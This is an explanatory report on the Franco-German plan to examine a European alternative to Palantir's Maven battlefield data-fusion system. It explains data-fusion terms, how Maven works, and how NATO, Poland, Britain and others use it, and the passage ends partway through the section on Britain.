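# Battlefield data fusion and the Franco-German search for an alternative to Palantir

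## The Franco-German plan and the terms needed to follow it

Battlefield data fusion is the use of software to combine reports from satellites, radars, drones, other sensors and soldiers into one account of what is where. Armed forces rely on such software because they now collect far more data than a commander can read. According to TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, a September 2026 article on a technology news site, what a general sees depends on the software that does the fusing. The choice of supplier therefore matters a good deal. NATO's supplier is Palantir, an American company, and in July 2026 France and Germany agreed to examine a European alternative.

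Officials and journalists often confuse four terms in this debate. Data fusion is the narrowest. If a radar detects something moving along a road, a drone films a truck there, and a soldier reports a vehicle by radio, fusion means working out whether these are three vehicles or one and recording the answer once.

The result goes into a common operational picture, the shared map-like view of forces and events that a headquarters works from. The picture also includes things no sensor can measure, such as the boundary between two brigades. A command-and-control (C2) system includes this picture along with the other software and procedures that commanders use to follow events, plan and give orders.

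The fourth term, data-integration platform, comes from business computing and means software that connects separate databases and feeds so that people can search and analyse them together. Such software is not specifically military, and Britain's National Health Service also has a contract with Palantir.

Sources label this kind of software inconsistently. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) quotes a description of Palantir's main military product as a "command-and-control software platform", while *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (The News International, 2026) calls the same purchase "decision-support software". The German government's internal notes call its own project a data-integration platform. These different labels can hide real differences between products. An army that bought only a tool for connecting databases would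 still need a tool for planning and giving orders.

### Palantir

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale and others founded Palantir Technologies in 2003, in the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA's investment fund was an early backer, and Karp is the chief executive. The company's software combines and analyses large volumes of information from different sources. According to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026), its customers include armed forces, intelligence agencies, police and private companies, which use the software to find patterns, assess threats and support decisions. Gotham is its long-standing product for intelligence, police and military users, and Foundry is the counterpart for companies and civilian agencies.

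The product at issue is the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven, which Palantir originally developed for the Pentagon. It takes in data from satellites, radars, drones, other sensors and intelligence reports. Commanders use it to follow events and plan operations.

European politicians and reporters now talk about "a Palantir alternative" much as if Palantir were the name for this whole category of software, mostly because of the record of Palantir's Maven software. According to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report of November 2026, the Pentagon has adopted Maven as its core military software and Ukraine has used it widely against Russia. Some government and military officials told Reuters that Europe has no exact equivalent in scale, deployment or operational experience.

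Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for the alliance's modernisation, has been blunter. InternetUA's *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting, cites his view that NATO currently has no real alternative to Palantir. Vandier added that Europe's most realistic short-term aim is control over its data, and that full technological autonomy is further off. Controlling data is a much more modest goal than replacing Maven, and a state could in principle achieve it while still running American software.

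The search for an alternative also has to do with Palantir's reputation. Karp argues that the company helps Western governments reduce terrorism, counter adversaries and strengthen democratic institutions. Its founders are also politically active in their own right. *Palantir wants to ‘defend the West,’ but the West is wary* (2026) describes Lonsdale railing against "woke" culture and defending American supremacy against European regulators, and Thiel casting people who would slow technology as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In April 2026 the company published a text, soon nicknamed its manifesto, that urged Silicon Valley to support Western democracies by developing AI weapons, according to InternetUA's summary.

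The rhetoric bears on whether a European parliament will readily vote money for Maven, though not on whether the system works. The feature on Palantir and the West suggests that it may be backfiring in France, Germany and Britain. Karp has not softened it. In a June interview with the German newspaper *Bild*, he dismissed Germany's refusal to consider his company as "conversations about witchcraft", as TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* reported the following month.

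### The declaration of 17 July 2026

The Franco-German Defence and Security Council brings together the two countries' leaders and their foreign and defence ministers. It met on 17 July 2026 at Nörvenich Air Base in western Germany. According to *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026) by OSW, a Warsaw think tank, the co-chairs were President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and the meeting took place just before a joint session of the two cabinets in nearby Brühl.

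The conclusions of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) cover topics from nuclear deterrence to Lebanon. Only one sentence, the last of eight lettered items on defence cooperation, deals with military software. In it, the two states undertake to "examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone" in order "to foster data sovereignty". Data sovereignty here means a state's legal and practical control over where its data is stored and who can access it.

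In the same sentence, they say they will consider data-centric security (protection that travels with each piece of data instead of guarding only the network around it), artificial intelligence, and cloud solutions from both countries. Their examples are "the French ARCADIA solution as well as comparable German solutions". Arcadia is the AI-supported command-and-control system that the French armed forces are developing with industry.

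The governments commit only to examining the digital backbone, but they go further on other items on the same list. They "will define" a common European standard for combat aircraft and the drones that fly with them. They will also "continue the implementation" of JEWEL, a missile early-warning initiative, and they promise to bring research on networked armoured vehicles to the proof-of-concept stage. The digital backbone is among the weaker commitments, along with missile defence, where they will "explore" cooperation, and long-range missiles, where they will "assess" opportunities.

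The German version contains no firmer promise. The courtesy translation, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council's *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), uses *prüfen*, to check or examine, the same verb it uses for the long-range missiles. The two governments could therefore study the idea for a year and then drop it without breaking their promise.

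The sentence gives no budget, supplier or date, and it names a French system but no German one. It does not specify whether the two countries would share one system or exchange data between two national systems. It also does not require interoperability, the ability of different countries' systems to exchange data and use it. This omission is a little odd, because interoperability is the stated purpose of the item on combat aircraft, and both armies belong to an alliance that uses Maven. The conclusions mention neither Palantir nor Maven, although the governments do state a general aim of reducing their "strategic dependencies".

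Right after the list, the plan provides for a regular dialogue between Germany's state secretary for armament and innovation and the head of the French procurement agency, with the two countries taking turns as host. This is the closest the plan comes to a mechanism for carrying out the work. The dialogue will cover all relevant questions of joint armament and defence innovation, presumably including battlefield data fusion.

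The conclusions also do not define "digital backbone". According to a press release the German defence ministry (BMVg) issued the same day, *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026), the two countries are examining an AI-supported European data-analysis platform to fuse information from systems such as drones, satellites and radars. Maven does this kind of work. The wording both governments agreed is vaguer, and could equally describe secure cloud storage and common data rules, with each army running its own applications. Such a system would serve data sovereignty but would not give any headquarters a substitute for Maven.

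Some press coverage overstated the commitment in the text. TNW's July article had "pledge to build" in its headline and opened with a pledge "to develop" a European alternative, though its next sentence correctly quoted the undertaking as one to examine. InternetUA's summary described only a promise to consider the possibility. The German Federal Government gave the item little prominence. Its account of the leaders' press conference, *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026), lists air defence, stand-off weapons and the tank maker KNDS among the main points on defence but leaves out the digital backbone.

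Earlier Franco-German work on civilian technology is part of the background to the plan's ambition and caution. In June, a month before the declaration, the two countries issued a joint paper on digital sovereignty, available from the German digital ministry, BMDS (2026), with a disclaimer excluding defence and national security. On the day of the declaration, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) set out measures on computing, research and investment in AI that should "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers". The sentence about the digital backbone extends the same aim to defence.

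The other is the failure of the Future Combat Air System, the fighter aircraft that was meant to be the flagship of joint European armament. Industrial rivalries had forced Paris and Berlin to scrap it only weeks before the July meetings, according to The Star's *Franco-German defence cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (2026), a Reuters report. Merz spoke at the press conference of a "sobering reality". After that, a promise to study something, with a place reserved for each country's industry, was probably about the most either side could sign. TNW's September article describes the phrase about comparable German solutions as diplomacy rather than a decision. Internal German notes that Politico obtained that month support that reading, since they show officials wary of depending on French suppliers.

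### From NATO's purchase to December 2026

The sequence below includes purchases by both intelligence services and armies, which are easy to confuse. The French company ChapsVision, which has taken work from Palantir at both countries' domestic intelligence agencies, sells those agencies data-analysis software. Their choice of ChapsVision is evidence of political will, but weak evidence that anyone in Europe can replace a command-and-control system.

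Accounts of the German case also differ. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) describes the agency as replacing an existing Palantir contract, while DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) reports that the agency decided against awarding one.

- **2025:** NATO buys Maven.
- **October 2025:** Poland's defence ministry signs a letter of intent to work with Palantir.
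- **14 May 2026:** DW reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, has picked a French system over Palantir's.
- **June 2026:** France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, announces that it will replace Palantir with ChapsVision's ArgonOS, six months after renewing its Palantir contract.
- **Mid-June 2026:** French forces begin using Arcadia in a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland, according to The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026).
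- **17 June 2026:** France and Germany issue their joint paper on digital sovereignty, which excludes defence.
- **17 July 2026:** The two governments agree at Nörvenich to examine a European sovereign digital backbone.
- **3 September 2026:** Politico reports on the internal German notes about Arcadia.
- **Second week of November 2026:** The German defence company Helsing unveils Clarity, its military intelligence software.
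- **Mid-November 2026:** Reuters reports, from a person familiar with the matter, that Germany's shortlist for a military data platform does not include Palantir.
- **27 November 2026:** Poland, which had been evaluating European rivals in June, signs a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million.
- **27 November 2026:** Karp tells European journalists that the officials responsible for innovation policy either lack competence or are unwilling to make difficult decisions.
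- **End of December 2026:** The French procurement agency's own deadline for awarding at least some of the Arcadia contracts.

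## How software combines battlefield data, as publicly described

Any European alternative will face comparison with Maven, and the public record now gives a fair idea of what Maven does. Most of that record comes from the Pentagon office that runs it, the NATO team introducing it, and Palantir itself, all of which have a stake in the product. Even CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, relies partly on unpublished Palantir documentation. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven publicly at Palantir's AIPCon conference in March 2026. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official dismissed the demonstration as an "extended Palantir commercial" and said it did not show the platform's full scope. Such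 accounts are decent evidence that a function exists, but none reports how often the current system is wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well it works.

### From drone video to a general platform

Project Maven began because US drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for small anomalies. In 2017 Deputy Defence Secretary Bob Work set up a team under Marine colonel Drew Cukor to apply AI to the task. A week into combat trials, the first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The team paired it with an existing Navy and Marine Corps tool that put each detection on a map. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018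 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

The software grew broader in scope as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, tried it out in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with the people involved and observation of one of the development exercises. Engineers sat with soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. At least 21 companies took part. Palantir was at one point a subcontractor to ECS Federal before it became the main vendor for the interface and workflow software.

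"Maven" has therefore come to mean both a Pentagon programme and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform. The programme includes image-recognition models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has overseen, and the platform displays the output of those models along with much else. European buyers are looking at the platform, but some of the AI that impresses people in American demonstrations may not be Palantir's.

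In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the platform become a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. The ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. Usage has also grown, though the figures need care. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months to a reported 20,000 users in May 2025. Stanley's testimony of May 2026 gives "over 50 thousand". Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the official figure had passed 100,000 by September.

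### Objects, situations and threats

Engineers had a vocabulary for data fusion long before Maven. In the 1980s a US defence research committee, the Joint Directors of Laboratories, drew up what became the standard textbook model, usually called the JDL model. It sorts fusion by what the software is meant to determine. In 2004 some of the model's architects restated the categories in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues).

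The lowest level assesses whether a raw signal, such as a cluster of pixels or a radio pulse, is anything at all. Object assessment then estimates what a single thing is, where it is and how it is moving, such as a truck heading north on a particular road. Situation assessment estimates how things are related. For example, six trucks, a fuel tanker and a radio vehicle travelling together are probably a supply unit, which probably belongs to a larger formation. Impact assessment, which the original model called threat refinement, estimates what the situation means for one's own forces and plans.

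Identifying situations is much harder than identifying objects. Ten vehicles can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and the software or the analyst has to pick one that fits the evidence. A brigade can also be either an object, if a commander cares where it is, or a situation, if the commander cares what it consists of.

Textbooks number these levels from zero to three, but the designers did not intend them as a sequence. Llinas and colleagues state that processing need not follow the numerical order, and that a system can assess the impact of a single object without first working out the wider situation. Passmore (2026), who catalogued 1,647 fusion methods in *Reclassifying Fusion*, complains that readers mistake the levels for steps in a production line.

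There is less public evidence about Maven at the higher levels of this scale. Several independent accounts describe it locating objects, and NATO has shown it helping analysts work out how an opposing force is organised. On threats, there is little beyond remarks by former officials that it can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions.

### Collecting the feeds

The software takes in intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces, as well as data from satellites, drones and radars. CSIS, citing reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, says the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave is chief data officer at SHAPE, the military headquarters in Belgium that runs NATO operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, Gustave (2026) lists NATO's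 sources as its member nations, its own commands and forces, and open-source information, and gives commercial suppliers such as Janes and Dataminr as examples of outside integrations. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that NATO also plans to put finished satellite intelligence in a shared archive, which would support applications such as Maven.

This stage should produce a stream of records, each with a time, a place and a source. The time matters most, because battlefield data goes stale. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley says commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery and now receive it within minutes, with detections already marked. That is a large gain if it holds generally, but a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour is still ten kilometres away after ten minutes. Supply data can be much older. Gustave describes traditional logistics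 planning as using data that staff update once a day, so that plans are often out of date on arrival.

Connections also fail. The Pentagon is installing local computers linked to Maven, which it calls edge nodes, with forward units, and Stanley's testimony describes plans for portable data centres that can work without any connection. A unit with its own node can keep working when the link drops, but its copy of the battlefield picture then starts to diverge from the headquarters' copy, and people or software have to reconcile the two afterwards. Stanley's testimony does not explain how Maven does this.

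### Finding objects in images

The rest of the software can do little with a satellite image until a person or a program has identified what is in it. The number of images makes this hard for people to do alone. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

Image-recognition models process the pictures or video and produce suggested labels and locations for objects. In Maven, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen, and a person can confirm or correct the label. CSIS, Probasco and the Pentagon's own demonstrations all describe this function, making it one of the best documented.

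Its weaknesses are also public. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Users sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Probasco treats this as justified scepticism. It is a fairly healthy sign, but it depends on users knowing the ground well enough to notice the drop in accuracy.

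Such failures are often due to missing labels. These models learn from images in which people have marked the objects, so they do badly on vehicles, seasons or landscapes that lack labelled examples. A single accuracy figure, such as the 80 per cent from the early trials, also may not show whether a model overlooks one truck in five or reports trucks that are not there, a difference that would matter to a headquarters.

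### Putting everything into one data model

The ontology is the shared data model that sets out what kinds of things exist, what can be recorded about each, and how they are related. For example, it could let software treat entries in one army's spreadsheet, records in another army's maintenance database, and labelled boxes from a drone feed all as data about vehicles.

Palantir's training material *What is the Foundry Ontology?* explains how Foundry, the company's civilian product, translates tables into objects. Each table becomes a type of object, each row an object of that type, each column a property, and each connection between two tables a link. For an air force, a table of aircraft would yield one object per aircraft, with fuel state and readiness as properties and a link to the airfield where it is based. Palantir's *Ontology building* also describes "actions", which are controlled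 ways for users to make changes, such as marking an aircraft as unserviceable. These descriptions are ordinary product documentation, but Palantir's statement that the ontology leads to better decisions is a sales claim.

In NATO's version, the ontology sits between the data sources and the applications. Gustave's slide calls it a "Semantic Model for How ACO Operates & Fights", where ACO is Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that SHAPE heads. A programmer can write an application once, for "units" or "airfields", without learning how each nation stores them. NATO says its staff can build applications in days or weeks instead of years. *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (AFCEA, 2026) reports that Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven team, told a conference in June 2026 that there were just under 50 new applications. At the end of that month he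 gave a figure of more than 50, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). Neither figure shows how many of the applications are in use.

Connecting old databases to such a model often takes more work than developing the AI. Engineers can copy a trained image model to every headquarters, but each database needs its own connection, which can break when the owner changes the format. CSIS notes that many sensors came with custom data formats, and that before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Differences in meaning are harder to resolve than differences in format. Software can easily convert litres to gallons when two countries record fuel in different units. But if one army counts a tank as "available" when it can drive and another only when it has a crew and ammunition, software can't convert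 one count into the other, and officers from both armies have to agree on a definition.

Combining data also requires deciding which database to trust, and the Pentagon is still working on this nine years after Project Maven began. According to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026), Stanley wants a separate Pentagon platform to speed up the search for "true authoritative data".

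NATO requires security labels that state who may see a piece of data. Rozouvan reports that NATO's version of Maven complies with two alliance standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, which cover these labels and how they attach to the data. When an old record has no label, the software cannot safely determine whether an ally may read it, so someone must check it by hand or leave it out.

In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Colonel Cukor said that before such software, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a recollection rather than a measurement, but Stanley made the same point about the AI in testimony: "the world's best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow". NATO's team connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year, which David presents as fast. Gustave's slide on the variety of equipment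 in the alliance gives a figure of about 150 different air systems, but has only the placeholder "xx" for land and maritime systems.

### Deciding whether two reports concern the same thing

A common data model puts reports side by side, but the software must still work out which of them refer to the same truck. This step is fusion in the narrow sense. The software compares the place, time and description in each report, and should attach matching reports to a single entry.

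If the software fails to match reports of the same truck, it can count one truck as three and make the enemy look stronger than it is. It can also wrongly match reports of two different trucks and count them as one. Gustave's list of data problems includes "double-counted" tanks, the same unit under different names in different databases, and impossible entries such as a truck travelling at 500 miles an hour. It also includes missing sensor readings, which software can fill with estimates from past patterns. That may be reasonable for fuel consumption, but a commander should be able to see that the figure is a guess.

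If one source places the truck in the village and another places it at the bridge, one of them may be mistaken, or the truck may have moved. Trusting the latest message does not resolve the conflict, because an old observation can arrive late. Llinas and colleagues point out that most common fusion methods assume all sources are equally reliable, which is often false. They recommend accounting for reliability and keeping rejected reports, so that the system can restore one if later evidence supports it.

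Public descriptions of Maven give little detail on any of this. In the March demonstration, Stanley described taking multiple data feeds and said "you then fuse it into a single visualization tool", which describes a shared display. A screen with three symbols for one truck, each from a different feed, would fit that description. Smith (2025), in *Effective defence intelligence requires effective data fusion and AI enablement*, distinguishes putting intelligence on one screen from fusing it object by object. The argument is correct, but it also suits the commercial interests of Janes, where Smith is technology chief, because the company sells carefully matched intelligence data.

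NATO is developing a separate tool called MEDUSA. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, it is meant to combine data from drones, radars and other sensors for the alliance's command systems, and to flag inputs that are degraded or deliberately false. NATO may be developing it because it considers Maven insufficient for this job, though large organisations also sometimes duplicate their own work.

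### Showing a common picture

The software plots the matched objects on a map. Users can switch types of data on and off, and many people can work on the same view at once. According to Stanley's testimony, US European Command has built a system on Maven to replace its older common operational picture.

Two officers viewing the same area on the common operational picture may see different information, because Maven restricts what users see according to their role and clearance. These restrictions allow American and allied officers to share one system. Palantir's documentation, as CSIS summarises it, also describes a feature that helps staff decide which intelligence they may release to partners and then sends it out.

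A clean map can mislead even when every entry was once true. A symbol from six hours ago looks the same as one from six seconds ago unless the map shows its age. An area with no symbols may be empty, or sensors may not have covered it. Older paper maps had these faults too, but users didn't expect them to update in real time.

### Supporting plans

To compare options for a plan, the software also needs data on which of one's own units are ready, what supplies they have, and how far they must travel. Gustave describes a NATO project that takes readiness data from all 32 members, uses AI to help clean up inconsistencies, and shows commanders which forces are available to carry out a plan. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO staff used Maven to automate parts of the scenario and the imaginary enemy's responses, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves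 Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

American demonstrations go further and show the software ranking the forces available for a strike, with a user giving the order. The Pentagon is now extending Maven to supply chains, force readiness and budgets. This is partly to fix a planning problem, because a plan can look sound on screen even when it relies on missiles that are no longer in stock. Stanley told Defense One that the war with Iran had exposed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

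The labels used by industry and government also start to matter in planning. Joint Warfare Centre (2025) called Maven NATO's first AI-enabled command-and-control system for warfighting. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), the former defence official who was unimpressed by the demonstration argued that a platform for sharing a picture and a platform for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". Maven has plainly been moving from sharing a picture towards commanding forces, but it is less clear how far NATO has followed. In March 2026 the deputy commander of NATO's Norfolk headquarters told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

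Claims about speed need the most caution. Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that they cut the time to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours". These may be different tasks, but Stanley defines neither. Probasco reports a firmer finding, that in exercises a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This is strong evidence of saved labour, but it comes from exercises, and the comparison gives no error rates.

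### Where language models come in

Maven's first AI analyzed images. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now process the text. At NATO, they identify people, places and equipment in raw intelligence reports and suggest how these are related. Analysts use the results to build an order of battle, a structured list of an opposing force's units. According to Gustave, NATO uses language models because analysts take too long to read the reports. NATO's version of Maven runs models from the French company Mistral and from Meta.

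In the American version, users can question the system in ordinary language, analyse documents they upload, and build small assistants for particular tasks. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but nobody has published the underlying figures. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the Pentagon also has a project to embed AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) in systems such as Maven, though this is not yet a documented function.

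A typical error in this extraction is a plausible statement that the source does not support. In its slides, NATO rightly calls the extracted relationships "suggested". An unchecked suggestion in the ontology can look just like a fact from an official database, and later searches will treat it as one.

The language models have proved replaceable, with some effort. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on its use, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said at the time that other models were not easy to switch on because classified networks require a lot of integration work. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move off Anthropic was nearly complete.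 The following month, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it was done and had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir has good reason to present the models as interchangeable. Even so, replacing the language model took months, compared with the years needed to build the connections to other systems.

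## What European armed forces use Palantir for

NATO and several European governments have already started building such connections around Palantir's software. The more data a headquarters has connected, the more work it would take to replace the software. Public information about who uses what is patchy. NATO has released dates, training events and user numbers for Maven but no price, while Poland gave a price before it had introduced the system. The Dutch government confirms that it uses Palantir but describes the use only in general terms.

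The table covers military users and one Danish contract whose buyer is unclear. Palantir's contracts with intelligence agencies and police forces have produced many of the headlines, but they involve different software and work.

| User | Software | Agreement | Price | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Allied Command Operations | Maven | Bought in March 2025 | Not disclosed | Fully operational since June 2026, with more headquarters to follow |
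| Poland | Maven, under the name Saturn | Five years, signed on 27 November 2026 | About $300 million | Signed, not yet introduced |
| Britain | Palantir software for military decision-making | Three years | £240 million | In place, with some calls to re-evaluate it |
| Netherlands | Palantir software on a small scale | In use since 2010 | Unclear | Government wants a European alternative within two years |
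| Ukraine | Maven | In use since Russia's full-scale invasion | Unclear | Widely used |
| Denmark (buyer unclear) | Maven and Foundry | Seven years | Unclear | Government looking for local replacements |

### NATO

On 25 March 2025 NATO's technology agency (NCIA) and Palantir finalised the purchase of a NATO version of Maven for Allied Command Operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists its purposes as fusing intelligence, targeting, following events on the battlefield, planning, and speeding up decisions. In June 2026 Colonel David told a conference that NATO's Maven team was working to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", AFCEA reported, so that data from one country's sensors can reach another country's weapons.

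NATO bought the system six months after outlining its requirement. Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the London defence think tank RUSI, called this "insane by defence standards" in comments reproduced in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). Sylvia said military software typically takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is usually out of date by then.

The lack of a competition presumably helped. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without inviting rival bids. A NATO official also said that, for technical reasons, Maven would be demonstrated at an interoperability exercise that spring but not officially tested alongside other systems. Because NATO did not make European companies compete with Maven, the purchase is weak evidence that Maven is better than European software.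 Outsiders also cannot judge whether NATO got a good price, because the contract's value was not disclosed, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*.

NATO staff first used Maven in an exercise in May 2025. That August, more than 100 people trained on it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway. The centre said there was one course for general users and another for developers. David described the next big exercise, Steadfast Duel, as the first real test of the software in Allied Command Operations. Steadfast Duel was also the first NATO exercise to train the alliance's three joint force commands, at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, at the same time.

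By March 2026 NATO had installed Maven at SHAPE in Belgium and at the joint force command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end of May*.

SHAPE announced on 30 June 2026 that Maven had reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June. The Joint Warfare Centre explains that this meant the software had met all of the command's requirements, and that NATO's security board had separately cleared it for the classified network. Staff may now use it on real missions as well as in exercises, but Allied Command Operations still had to extend it to all its subordinate headquarters.

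NATO's Maven had more than 10,000 users in summer 2026, David said in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, roughly a tenth of the Pentagon's figure. His team of eight, which was due to double in size within months, develops the system with engineers from Palantir and other NATO bodies.

European companies are also adapting their products to work with Maven. David told the June conference that NATO had integrated technology from French, German, Finnish and British companies. DIANA, NATO's defence innovation accelerator, had also just picked ten European prototypes for integration from 425 applications. This work gives European firms military customers and experience, which could help efforts to replace Palantir, but it also gives them a commercial reason to want Maven to stay.

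NATO bought Maven for its own headquarters, not for member states' armed forces, although officers from those forces use it when they serve in NATO posts. French and German officers already do. The letter confirming that Maven had met its requirements went to a French lieutenant general, Ludovic Pinon de Quincy, SHAPE's vice chief of staff. A German major general, Ruprecht von Butler, commands the Joint Warfare Centre and has praised Maven's performance in exercises. If France and Germany build an alternative, some of their officers will still have to know both systems.

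It is less clear how widely the member states themselves use Maven. In April 2025 a SHAPE representative told Janes that it was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". Rozouvan does not name the nine, and the publicly known contracts account for only a few of them. The figure might include countries that had no contract of their own but whose officers had access through an American or multinational headquarters, so it is a poor basis for counting European customers.

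### Poland

Poland took almost three years to do what NATO did in six months. It began tests, meetings and training with Palantir in December 2023, according to the Polish defence outlet Altair, and a year later the military's cyber command signed a memorandum with the company on AI, information technology and cybersecurity. In October 2025 the defence ministry signed a letter of intent covering the same three subjects. At the signing, the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called Palantir the "absolute leader in data management", according to PAP's *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC*.

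Eight months later the ministry was evaluating European rivals to Palantir, according to a single unnamed person cited in a Bloomberg report that The Star carried. The ministry did not respond to a request for comment. Silvano Sansoni, the chief executive of ChapsVision, said at the time that his company was in talks with "all the sensitive clients" in Poland. It is unclear whether Palantir was ever at risk of losing the deal. The ministry may have been looking for a real alternative, or for a better price from a supplier it had already praised in public.

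Poland's contract of 27 November 2026 was the first concrete result of these talks, according to *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* (Jones, 2026). It gives Poland five years of access to Maven for about $300 million. The seller is Palantir's Polish subsidiary, and the Polish version will be called Saturn.

Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) lists the intended uses as logistics, cyberdefence, training, reconnaissance and command. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026), citing a news service run by a publishing institute under the defence ministry, reports that Saturn is to produce a common picture and help select targets. It will run on both classified and unclassified systems.

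Kosiniak-Kamysz has promised the software to nearly all of the Polish military, and *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* quotes his list of recipients, from the General Staff and the operational command to the territorial defence forces and the support inspectorate. This plan is much broader than that of NATO, which bought Maven for its headquarters. Poland will also have to connect the databases of several commands, which presumably each use their own formats. In early December, the contract for Saturn had been signed, but the project was still at the planning stage.

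The ministry's process seems to have been more thorough than NATO's. According to the same news service, Poland's special services checked the software, and the General Staff, its subordinate commands and the cyber command analysed how well it met the army's needs. The state's legal office then approved the negotiated contract. But the news service belongs to the buyer, and the checks were internal. Activists and some politicians had marched to the presidential palace in early November to demand an independent, public risk audit and a parliamentary debate before any decision.

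Interoperability with NATO's operational and strategic commands was one of the criteria. This probably helped Palantir, because those commands already used Maven. A European product could have met the criterion by exchanging data with Maven in standard formats, but its maker would have had to prove that the exchange worked. NATO's purchase of Maven without a competition may therefore have influenced a national purchase in which other suppliers were at least considered.

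Combat experience also counted in Palantir's favour. Micha Matlak, who directs the Institute of Innovation and Technology, a Polish think tank, told Bloomberg that Poland "cannot afford to give up tools proven in war conditions". But Matlak also thinks European countries should develop their own combat management systems. Poland's contract does not rule this out, but it will tie up money and staff until late 2031.

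### Britain

The British defence ministry has a three-year, £240 million contract with Palantir. Its purpose, as Desmarais quotes it in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, is to support "strategic, tactical and live operational decision making" at different levels of classification. The software must also work with the Palantir systems that NATO and other allies use. Desmarais does not name the product, so the contract may or may not be for Maven itself.

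The price works out at £80 million a year, or about $107 million at the exchange rate in Bloomberg's July report. That is nearly twice what Poland will pay. The comparison is rough because neither government has published enough detail to show how many users or how much engineering work the money buys.

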